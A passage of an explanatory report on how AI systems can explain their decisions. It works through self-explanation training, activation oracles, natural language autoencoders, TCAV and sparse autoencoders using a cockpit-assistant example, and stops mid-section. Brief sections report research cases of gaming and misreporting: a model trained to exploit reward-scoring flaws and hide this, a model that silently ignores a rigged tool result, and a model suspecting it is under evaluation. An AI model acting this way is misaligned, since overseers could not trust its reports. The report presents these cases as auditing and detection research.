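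The results for features also suggest that an explainer needs activations similar to the target's more than it needs to be the same model. Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of its own features scored 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to the labels. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first taught it a conversion between the two models' activations. Llama 3 8B, an earlier relative of the target model, did about as well as the target. A manufacturer could therefore train a copy of the cockpit assistant as the explainer, and this would also require fewer examples. With only 0.8 per cent of the training features, the self-explainer reached 71 per cent of its final score for similarity to the labels, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its own.

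The labels used to train an explainer can be wrong. In one test, the trained model's descriptions predicted when a feature would be active slightly better than the labels it had learned from, which shows that some of those labels were poor. An explainer trained on systematically wrong labels would learn to repeat their errors.

### When the model changes

Li and colleagues trained a copy of the model to explain the original, which they left unchanged. In a product, the same model might both decide and explain, and training it to explain could change its decisions. Suppose the assistant used to switch to North when engineers removed the crosswind report, but after this training it recommends South with or without the report. If it has memorised its old explanation, it will still attribute its recommendation to the crosswind.

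Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether explanations follow such changes. They trained Qwen3-8B on a fixed set of explanations of its original behaviour and penalised it for changing that behaviour:

ℒ = −E[ log *p*(*e* | *q*) ] + λ E[ KL( *p*₀(*y* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*y* | *x*) ) ]

The first term is small when the model gives the stored explanation *e* for question *q*. The KL in the second term measures how far the model's probabilities for answer *y* to input *x* have moved from the original probabilities *p*₀, and λ sets the size of this penalty.

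The model's behaviour still drifted somewhat, so some stored explanations no longer described what the model now did. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79 per cent of cases involving hints, 82 per cent of those involving moral judgements that could depend on whether the user told the story in the first person, and 63 per cent of those involving refusals that could depend on the user's stated role. This is surprising because every training example described the old behaviour.

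Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues suspected that the training explanations must stay mostly true of the model as it changes. To test this, they rewrote the explanations at every training step so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour. The effect appeared when at least 70 per cent agreed and collapsed at 60 per cent. Their experiment with different learning rates gave evidence against this account, so other factors probably matter too.

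The explanations could also cover new behaviour. The researchers taught a model to answer nonsense questions while training it to explain its answers to ordinary ones. In 90.5 per cent of cases, the model then correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect its answers to the nonsense questions, although it had never seen an explanation for any of them. An airline would want this when the manufacturer updates the assistant. But both kinds of training happened together here, so the result doesn't show that explanations would cover behaviour added by an update months later.

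Guo and colleagues also replaced activations at many places in the network. Replacements that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This fits Atkinson and colleagues' finding that choosing and reporting overlap more in faithful models. However, each model learned to explain only one kind of cue, whereas a diversion involves many factors at once.

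### Asking an oracle

Supervised self-description covers only the kinds of question developers chose for training. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any question about activations they are given. An engineer could record the assistant's activations just before it writes "South", pass them to the oracle and ask, "Is the model thinking about the runway?"

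The oracle's prompt contains the question and a placeholder for each activation. At an early layer, the software adds the recorded activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at that position:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

The double bars denote a vector's magnitude, so the formula scales the recorded activation to match the magnitude of the oracle's own activation.

The training set had about a million examples in three groups. Some were questions about instructions the original model had received, such as to adopt a formal tone. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 words or word fragments that came before or after the recorded activations. The researchers knew every answer because they had the original text. Training took only 10 hours on one graphics processor for a model with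 eight billion weights.

To test whether oracles could report something not in the text, the researchers used models that hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, models had learned facts about fictional people, but the prompt gave only a person's name. Oracles for open models recovered about 14 per cent of the facts, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35 per cent. The open models themselves correctly answered over 80 per cent of open-ended questions about these people, although it is unclear how much of that information was present in the activations.

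Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty. An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason, since, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains, it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. In the cockpit, it could recover "crosswind 36, limit 30" and infer that North was unsuitable. Its explanation would then be no more faithful than one from any other model that had read the weather report.

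In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by about 10 per cent. If a pilot asks "Was it the crosswind?", the question gives the oracle a reason it can simply agree with. The researchers therefore give more weight to a description when nobody has suggested an explanation first.

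### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder uses two language models to put a model's internal activations into words. The verbaliser receives one activation and describes it. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Nobody needs to know in advance what the activation represents, because software can compare the rebuilt activation with the original.

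Training minimises the average squared difference:

ℒ = E[ ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² ]

Here *h* is the original activation, *z* is the verbaliser's description of it, and *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's reconstruction of *h* from that description. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write those that led to smaller reconstruction errors.

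Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E[ ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² ] / E[ ‖*h* − *h̄*‖² ]

where *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the descriptions reduced it to 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

A verbaliser that has never seen an activation in its input writes nonsense, so it needs initial training. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a language model would be considering at the end of each one. Training the verbaliser and the reconstructor on these guesses typically gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

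Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated the answer in advance and used that answer instead of the tool's, and an attribution graph supported this. A cockpit assistant could similarly quote the tower's wind report when it had based its recommendation on the forecast.

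Researchers can also edit a description to test whether what it describes affects the model's output. Before Claude wrote the second line of a couplet, the description of its activation mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse", used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. This successfully changed the rhyme about half the time. For the diversion, engineers could change "strong crosswind at North" to "light wind at North" in a description and see whether the assistant then recommended North. If it did, that would be much better evidence that the crosswind had affected its recommendation than the description alone.

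The method has also helped in an audit with a known answer. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in its training, and to hide this. An AI agent then had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, without access to the data that had implanted that motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an autoencoder, but in less than 3 per cent without one, even with other interpretability tools.

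### How often the descriptions are false

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model has just read. In the couplet example, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected it to fall, because removing a true statement from a description generally harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one.

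Statements about general themes are more reliable than statements about details. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64 per cent of statements about themes were true of the text, compared with 28 per cent of those naming people, places or other entities and 24 per cent of those about specific details. Statements are also more likely to be true if they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions. This is sensible for research, but the pilot's question often depends on a detail, such as whether the assistant used a crosswind of 27 or 36 knots.

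Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split the autoencoders' descriptions into claims and compared each with the source text. For all four, the text contradicted or failed to support more than three-quarters of the claims. When the researchers repeated the training on three models, the rate of such claims rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found that it stayed flat on its own models.

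A claim can be faithful even if nothing in the text supports it. If Claude is already planning to write "rabbit", a description that mentions a rabbit is correct even though the word hasn't appeared yet. But an invented quotation is still an error, and so are the several different "real names" that one description gave for the same singer.

Despite these errors, a second language model given only a description picked the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. The descriptions clearly contain information about the activation, but a reader can't tell which statements contain it.

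Lek and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west, and a description narrows this to east or west. That is useful information, but the average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the description earns no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards the description for helping to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, the description now helps because it rules out north.

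| Model | Anthropic's release | Standard training repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

These are the percentages of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support. Flow-NLA reduces them while keeping the descriptions about as useful, but even its lowest percentage is too high for a pilot to trust any one statement. Lek and colleagues point out that Flow-NLA still rewards descriptions more for predicting the activation than for being true.

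### False words can give a good reconstruction

Suppose the verbaliser writes "fog at North" whenever the assistant's activation represents a strong crosswind there. The reconstructor could learn to rebuild the crosswind activation perfectly from "fog". The description would then get the best possible score even though it gives the pilot the wrong reason.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection in general terms in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Reconstruction shows that the words contain enough information to identify an activation, but the same words can wrongly explain what the activation does. The researcher Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found early evidence of this gap. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates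 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also describes a case in which the reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim.

In a robustness study that Lek and colleagues cite, researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with 20,000 documents. One started from Claude's ordinary guesses, and the other started from statements that Claude had been told to make false but related to each passage. Claude then judged the trained autoencoders' descriptions of 1,000 new passages. A statement counted as "implausible" if it was false of the passage, however convincing it sounded.

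| Starting descriptions | Final FVE | True statements before reinforcement | True statements after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. Someone who saw only the reconstruction scores could not have told which one had learned from false descriptions. The first, ordinary autoencoder also became less truthful during training.

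The experiment used one small, fairly old model, and the false descriptions usually still quoted the passage's last word correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the part of each description about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67, so the reconstructor may have relied mostly on a few true words and very little on the false statements. It may instead have learned to decode the false statements, as in the fog example, and the study does not determine which happened.

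Training removed some kinds of irrelevant text. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description, it disappeared within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, presumably because it took up space without helping to reconstruct the activation. But a false statement that varies with the activation can remain, because it may help with the reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had acknowledged from the start that nothing in the training objective forces a description to match the activation's meaning. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, which reduced the FVE only slightly. This is good evidence that the reconstructor does not rely on peculiar wording. But it does not answer the objection, because a false description such as "fog at North" remains false when paraphrased or translated.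 Edits that change the model's behaviour as predicted are stronger evidence against it, although the researchers have demonstrated these in only a few cases.

### What the descriptions leave out

Even a description with no false statements could miss the reason for a decision. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't express some of the information in its activations. They give the example of a model that can't describe a hidden trigger for its unusual behaviour, though other tools might detect it. The researchers don't know how much information a model can't express, but they say this has not been an obstacle in their audits so far.

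An autoencoder also reads only one layer at one position in the text, so it can miss information stored elsewhere. In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned the model's individual habits but not the motive behind them. In another test, Claude wrote that it suspected it was in a safety evaluation, yet the descriptions of activations right beside that statement did not mention this suspicion. So if a description leaves out "crosswind", that is only weak evidence that the crosswind played no part.

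An activation may represent the crosswind because the assistant has just read the weather report, even if the recommendation depends on something else. The autoencoder describes what an activation contains at one point, not how later layers use it, so engineers would still need to change the activation and observe the result to learn whether the crosswind affected the recommendation.

### Time, cost and errors in the cockpit

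An autoencoder writes about 500 words or word fragments for each activation. A computer that produces 100 a second would take five seconds to write one description. Checking 50 positions in the assistant's text would produce up to 25,000 words or fragments. Several computers could share the work, but the pilot could not read all the output, so another model would have to summarise it and might add its own errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for reading every position in texts longer than about 10,000 words or word fragments. Training also takes a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors.

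An activation oracle can give a short answer to a single question, so it should respond much faster. Its main problem is that its guesses sound as confident as its other answers. The manufacturer would have to measure how often its answers about diversions were right before showing any to the pilot. Both methods need access to activations, which an airline or manufacturer that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

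A model trained on an answer key could respond almost immediately, "Without the crosswind report, I would recommend North." In Li and colleagues' test with hints, about one in six such predictions was wrong. Comparing the airports again without the report would give the actual result and might take only seconds longer. The trained prediction is therefore most useful for choosing which factors to test when there are too many to test them all. Li and colleagues say that users must always check these descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

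Autoencoders are better suited to investigators, who have time to compare many descriptions and may not know what to ask. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the answer began, as if the user's first language were not English. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training examples and found prompts that had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language. In the same way, an investigator might discover that the assistant treated North as an unfamiliar airport, then check how often the airport appeared in the training data.

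## When the machine's concepts do not match the user's

An investigator who reports that the assistant "treated North as an unfamiliar airport" has translated activations into a human concept. Every explanation in the pilot's terms depends on such a translation. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, write it as a function

*g*: *E*ₘ → *E*ₕ

where *E*ₘ is the space of a network's internal states and *E*ₕ is the space of human concepts. They note that *g* may fail for some internal states and can't cover every human concept.

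The assistant may not have an internal quantity for "bad weather at North", because ordinary training rewards only good recommendations. Suppose South's score should be 2*w* + *r*, where *w* is how bad the weather at North is and *r* is how wet its runway is. One network might compute *w* and *r* separately. Another might compute *p* = *w* + *r* and *q* = *w* − *r*, then add 1.5*p* + 0.5*q*, which gives the same total. No single activation in this network represents the weather, although engineers can recover it as (*p* + *q*)/2. A third network might compute 2*w* + *r* directly from the raw inputs. It would make the same recommendations, but nobody could recover *w* from that one number.

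### Looking for a concept in an ordinary network

Engineers can use Kim and colleagues' method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), to look for combinations such as (*p* + *q*)/2 in a network that nobody built around named concepts. They first collect a set of inputs that show the concept, which here are situations with bad weather at North, and a random set of other inputs. Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept in some experiments. The engineers then run the network on both sets, record the activations at one layer, and fit a flat boundary that separates the two groups. The direction perpendicular to this boundary is the concept activation vector, *v*.

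The next step is to measure how much the output depends on that direction:

*S*(*x*) = lim_{ε→0} [ *h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*)) ] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *f*(*x*) is the layer's activations for input *x*, and *h* computes South's score from them. The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the score rises with each activation. In a layer with only two activations, if *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (3, 1), then

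*S* = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

so a small step towards "bad weather at North" raises South's score by 2.6 times the size of the step. The TCAV score is the share of cases with the same output for which *S* is positive. If *S* is positive on 170 of 200 flights where the assistant recommended South, the score is 0.85.

TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network's predictions are to a concept that people choose, can work well when they choose the right one. Kim and colleagues trained image networks on photographs with captions, such as a cab with the word "cab" below it, so that some networks relied on the picture and others on the caption. They then asked 50 people which one a network relied on. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reports that only 52 per cent answered correctly from maps of important pixels, but people were almost always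 right when they saw TCAV scores.

### Features first, names afterwards

TCAV can find only concepts that somebody thought to collect examples of. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations instead. It's a small network that converts an activation vector *x* into a longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *x* from that list:

*z* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), *x̂* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d

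Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* to make *x̂* close to *x* while keeping few entries of *z* active. The simple function σ can set entries to zero. Each entry of *z* is a feature, similar to the features in Anthropic's attribution graphs.

The features come without names. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes the usual way to label them. One language model writes a label for a feature, and a second model uses the label to predict whether the feature will be active on new examples. Labels that lead to more accurate predictions score higher. Engineers could use this procedure to find a feature labelled "bad weather at North" that nobody had looked for.

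Either method could give the pilot a sentence such as "I chose South because of bad weather at North." That sentence can be wrong in at least four ways.

### The concept is there, but the decision does not use it

As with an autoencoder's descriptions, finding "bad weather at North" in the activations does not show that the recommendation depends on it. If the gradient in the earlier example were (4, −3), the sensitivity would be

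4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0

and a step towards "bad weather" would not change South's score, even if the fitted boundary identified bad weather perfectly.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, measured a milder version of this in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Munigety found sparse autoencoder features that were strongly active when a particular name was the right answer and much less active when it was wrong. Removing one of these features reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73. But the model was still right on 98 per cent of prompts after Munigety removed fifteen of them at once. The more selective features tended to have less effect (correlation −0.56).

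When the prompts changed, the features often remained active as before, but their effects on the output fell substantially. An engineer who checked only that the "bad weather" feature was active in new conditions would miss this drop. The experiment covers one small model and one simple task, so it can't show how common the problem is in current systems.

Sensitivity can also understate a factor's importance. Suppose the assistant rejects North whenever the crosswind exceeds 30 knots and otherwise ignores the wind. At 36 knots, the crosswind decides the matter, but a tiny change in it makes no difference, so the sensitivity is zero. In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) criticise TCAV for relying on gradients, which describe only small changes, and for assuming that a flat boundary can separate a concept from everything else. They use a neural network to detect concepts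 instead. Engineers would still have to make a large change to the weather and run the assistant again to find out whether the weather mattered.

### The examples decide the direction

Engineers might collect examples of bad weather at North from winter nights, when most of it occurs. The resulting direction could partly represent darkness. The assistant would then appear to detect bad weather on a clear January night.

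Kim and colleagues found a similar association when they fitted a direction to photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three pictures that best matched "CEO" were all pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the photographs. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which different sets of examples led to inconsistent conclusions about the same kind of explanation.

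Even randomly chosen pictures produce a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore typically fit each concept 500 times, with different random counterexamples, and keep it only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. This removes directions that are just noise, but it would probably not remove the darkness from "bad weather at North", because every run uses the same winter examples, which would bias every result the same way. Sorting past flights by how strongly they match the direction would help more. If engineers found clear nights near the top, they would know that they needed better examples.

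### Several concepts fit the same activation

Storms bring wind, rain and low cloud together, so the directions for these concepts are likely to overlap. Suppose the directions for "strong crosswind" and "heavy rain" have an inner product of 0.8, where 1 means they are identical. If South's score depended only on the crosswind, with a sensitivity of 1, its measured sensitivity to rain would still be 0.8. The assistant could then tell the pilot it had rejected North because of rain, and she might expect it to recommend North on a dry, windy day.

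Kim and colleagues observed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have overlapping directions. They suggested fitting a boundary between the two concepts. For the assistant, that means comparing dry, windy days with wet, calm ones, and North may not have had enough of either.

Sparse autoencoders do not determine which concept is right. A small autoencoder might have one feature for bad weather in general, while a larger one might divide it into fog, ice and crosswind. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues whose title states that sparse autoencoders "do not find canonical units of analysis", meaning there is no single correct list of features to discover. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that similar performance does not guarantee the same features. Two engineering teams could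 therefore analyse the same assistant with equally good tools and give the pilot different reasons for its decisions.

### The label is too broad or too narrow

Suppose a feature is active on 100 weather reports, 90 of which describe snow at North. A labelling model reads some of these reports and labels the feature "bad weather at North", which fits 90 per cent of the active cases. But the data also contain 310 other reports of bad weather at North, mostly fog and wind, on which the feature is inactive. The feature therefore detects only 90 of the 400 reports of bad weather there, or 22.5 per cent. The label is too broad, and a pilot who saw no "bad weather" warning on a foggy day would wrongly conclude that the assistant had found the weather acceptable.

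A label can also be too narrow. If the feature responds to poor visibility at any airport, calling it "bad weather at North" hides that it would also count against South.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which trains a model to write feature labels, filters its training data for such mistakes. The instructions for the model that judges the labels warn against vague words such as "things" and "terms", and against labels that describe only the topic of the whole sentence. Labels are also scored to reveal bad ones, but *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in these scores to choices in the labelling and scoring procedure. Certifying a label for scoring above 0.8 would therefore be useful only if the manufacturer also kept the procedure the same.

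In an older example, researchers at OpenAI found a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) think the name encourages people to assume the network's concept matches their own, when it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

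### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The assistant may also have learned a concept that pilots lack. For example, a certain combination of wind direction, temperature and terrain might make landings at North difficult even under a clear sky. If the assistant used the closest human label, "bad weather", the pilot would look outside and think the assistant was wrong.

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts of this kind in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along the continuation it preferred with those along worse ones, and searched for a direction *v* that separated them:

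minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations *t* steps into the better and worse continuations. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in *v*, favours directions that involve few activations. For a concept that AlphaZero's plan avoids, the researchers reversed the inequality. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves as best, so that the concepts would be advanced.

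The researchers first checked the method on concepts that people already had. The inequality held in 99 per cent of test cases for concepts about which pieces were on the board, but in only 76 per cent for a set of concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Some human concepts may therefore not have a clean direction in AlphaZero. Strengthening a known concept's direction inside the network could improve AlphaZero's results on puzzles about that concept, which is evidence that the network used it.

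Schut and colleagues tested whether each new concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the later version on the concept's positions. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

A novelty filter then removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in the activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, and again from the same number of positions from human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction. About 17 of every 1,000 concepts would have passed both filters.

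Four top grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

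All four grandmasters improved after the training, from a combined 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In an example of one concept, AlphaZero provoked a small weakness near the opponent's king, which later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the training and two of four afterwards. Another player found the right move for a different concept before the training but missed it afterwards.

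The results are promising, but the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The new puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's continuations. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues say that players sometimes mentioned this move in their comments but then played something else, perhaps out of habit.

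A grandmaster has time to study a position and can fit a new idea into thousands of familiar ones. Pilots could learn a machine's concept from examples in a simulator, but not during a diversion. The airline would still need to check that they had learned it correctly. A suitable test, proposed in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), is whether the person can predict how the machine would apply the concept to new examples.

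### New words for machine concepts

None of the concepts the grandmasters studied had a name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining words for such concepts, so that people can refer to them briefly and combine them with ordinary language. If the difficult conditions at North were called "shelf air", the assistant could say "shelf air at North until 15:00", and users would be less likely to confuse them with ordinary bad weather. A useful word has to apply in many situations but be specific enough to be informative.

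They consider the objection that existing words are enough, since a long description can express any concept. They reply that this may be possible, but repeating the description every time would be cumbersome. They also consider the objection that better models will come to share human concepts, but they expect the opposite from systems that outperform people, because such systems will have more to teach.

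In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with Gemma 3 4B, a small language model. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word. The training examples contained requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, followed by answers of the desired kind. The model learned to respond to the word and could often describe its meaning, although no training example had defined it.

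The researchers checked these descriptions by using them in place of the new word in the request. In the table, 0 per cent means the model answered as usual, and 100 per cent means its answers showed the concept as strongly as the training examples did.

| Concept | New word | Model's description of it | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
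| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A stronger model had condensed the answers to twelve questions into the descriptions. These usually worked well, but the one for "like" missed most of the effect. Some synonyms worked for reasons that people would not guess. Gemma's synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" shortened its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the responses of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A pilot who read "lack" as an explanation would learn nothing from it, even though the word changed the model's behavior.

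Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) ran a small follow-up with Mistral 7B, *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, in which they trained a word for child-friendly answers. The word scored 69.2 per cent on the same scale, compared with 85.7 per cent for a plain written instruction. When they asked the model to describe the word, it occasionally invented other words, including "poornessily".

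Most of these experiments taught a model a concept that people already had. One came closer to the pilot's problem by teaching Gemma a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigned a higher probability. Gemma produced such answers 66.7 per cent of the time with the new word and 28.1 per cent with a handful of examples in the prompt. The experiments did not test whether a person could learn the word and then predict which answers Gemini would rate as more probable.

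### Three ways to deal with the mismatch

Developers can restrict the machine to human concepts, teach people the machine's concepts, or accept an approximate explanation and state how approximate it is. Each option would have a different effect on a pilot with little time.

Rudin's argument for readable models supports restricting the machine to concepts the user understands, and concept bottlenecks are one way to do this. This approach is the easiest for the pilot, who can read "crosswind above limit" in a second and check it. But it can make the recommendation worse. An assistant that cannot represent "shelf air" may send her to North on a clear day when a less restricted one would have chosen South. If developers relax the restriction to recover accuracy, the values of the named concepts may include information that their names don't describe.

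Schut et al. and Hewitt et al. would rather extend what people know. The pilot then keeps the benefit of the better recommendation, but she has to learn the concept before the flight and remember it under stress, perhaps after months without using it. Language models may not be ready to teach such concepts, since *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that their explanations are not yet good enough to teach people a strategy in its experiment. However, knowledge from machines can last once people have it. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), groups whose first learners had learned from machine agents still outperformed all-human groups in the final generation of learners. Software updates are a harder problem for an airline, because a retrained assistant might no longer have the concept its pilots learned, or might have a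 slightly different one under the same name.

Miller and Elton both accept approximate explanations. Yeh and colleagues' review describes a way to state the error for a set of concepts, the completeness score:

η = (*A*_concepts − *A*_chance) / (*A*_model − *A*_chance)

*A*_model is the network's accuracy, *A*_concepts is the best accuracy anyone can recover from the concept values alone, and *A*_chance is the accuracy of guessing. If the assistant picks the better of two airports 90 per cent of the time, and the best accuracy possible from its named concepts alone is 80 per cent, the score is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.75. In an example from the review, the output depends on whether an odd number of conditions hold, and leaving out a single condition reduces the score from 1 to 0.

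Even when a set of concepts has been checked for completeness, each concept still needs a test of whether it matters. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) show that, under simplifying assumptions, completeness measures whether concepts are sufficient for an output, while a version of the TCAV score measures whether a concept is necessary. A manufacturer would want both figures before letting the assistant give "bad weather at North" as a reason.

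The pilot has little use for either figure in flight. "Completeness 0.75" is an average over many decisions, and she can't tell from it whether the missing quarter matters today. Restricting the assistant to human concepts is the best choice for wind, fuel and runway length. For radar images and other inputs where the match is poor, the manufacturer could decide in advance how close the match must be for the assistant to give a reason. When the match falls short, the screen could show "South preferred. No reliable reason available." She could read that as quickly as a false explanation, and she would know to compare the airports herself.

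## What explanations during use do to pilots' and other users' decisions

If the screen shows "No reliable reason available", the pilot should compare the airports herself. Only experiments with people can show whether she does, and whether a good explanation would have led her to a better choice. These experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is how far users say they would rely on the system, agreement is how often they follow its advice, error detection is how often they reject wrong advice, and decision quality is how often they make a good choice.

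In an invented example of how far these can diverge, pilots face 100 diversions and the assistant recommends the right airport in 80 of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that a pilot who rejects right advice always chooses a wrong airport, and that one who rejects wrong advice always chooses the right one.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Agreement | Errors caught | Good decisions |
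|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 8 | 72 | 12 | 76 |
| Persuasive explanation | 76 | 16 | 92 | 4 | 80 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 76 | 4 | 80 | 16 | 92 |

The persuasive explanation increases agreement and slightly improves decisions, but pilots catch only 4 errors instead of 12. They make 80 good decisions, as many as the assistant would have made alone. A study that measured only trust or agreement would probably rank this explanation first, although it produces the most overreliance, which means accepting wrong recommendations.

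### A risk estimate that reduced checking

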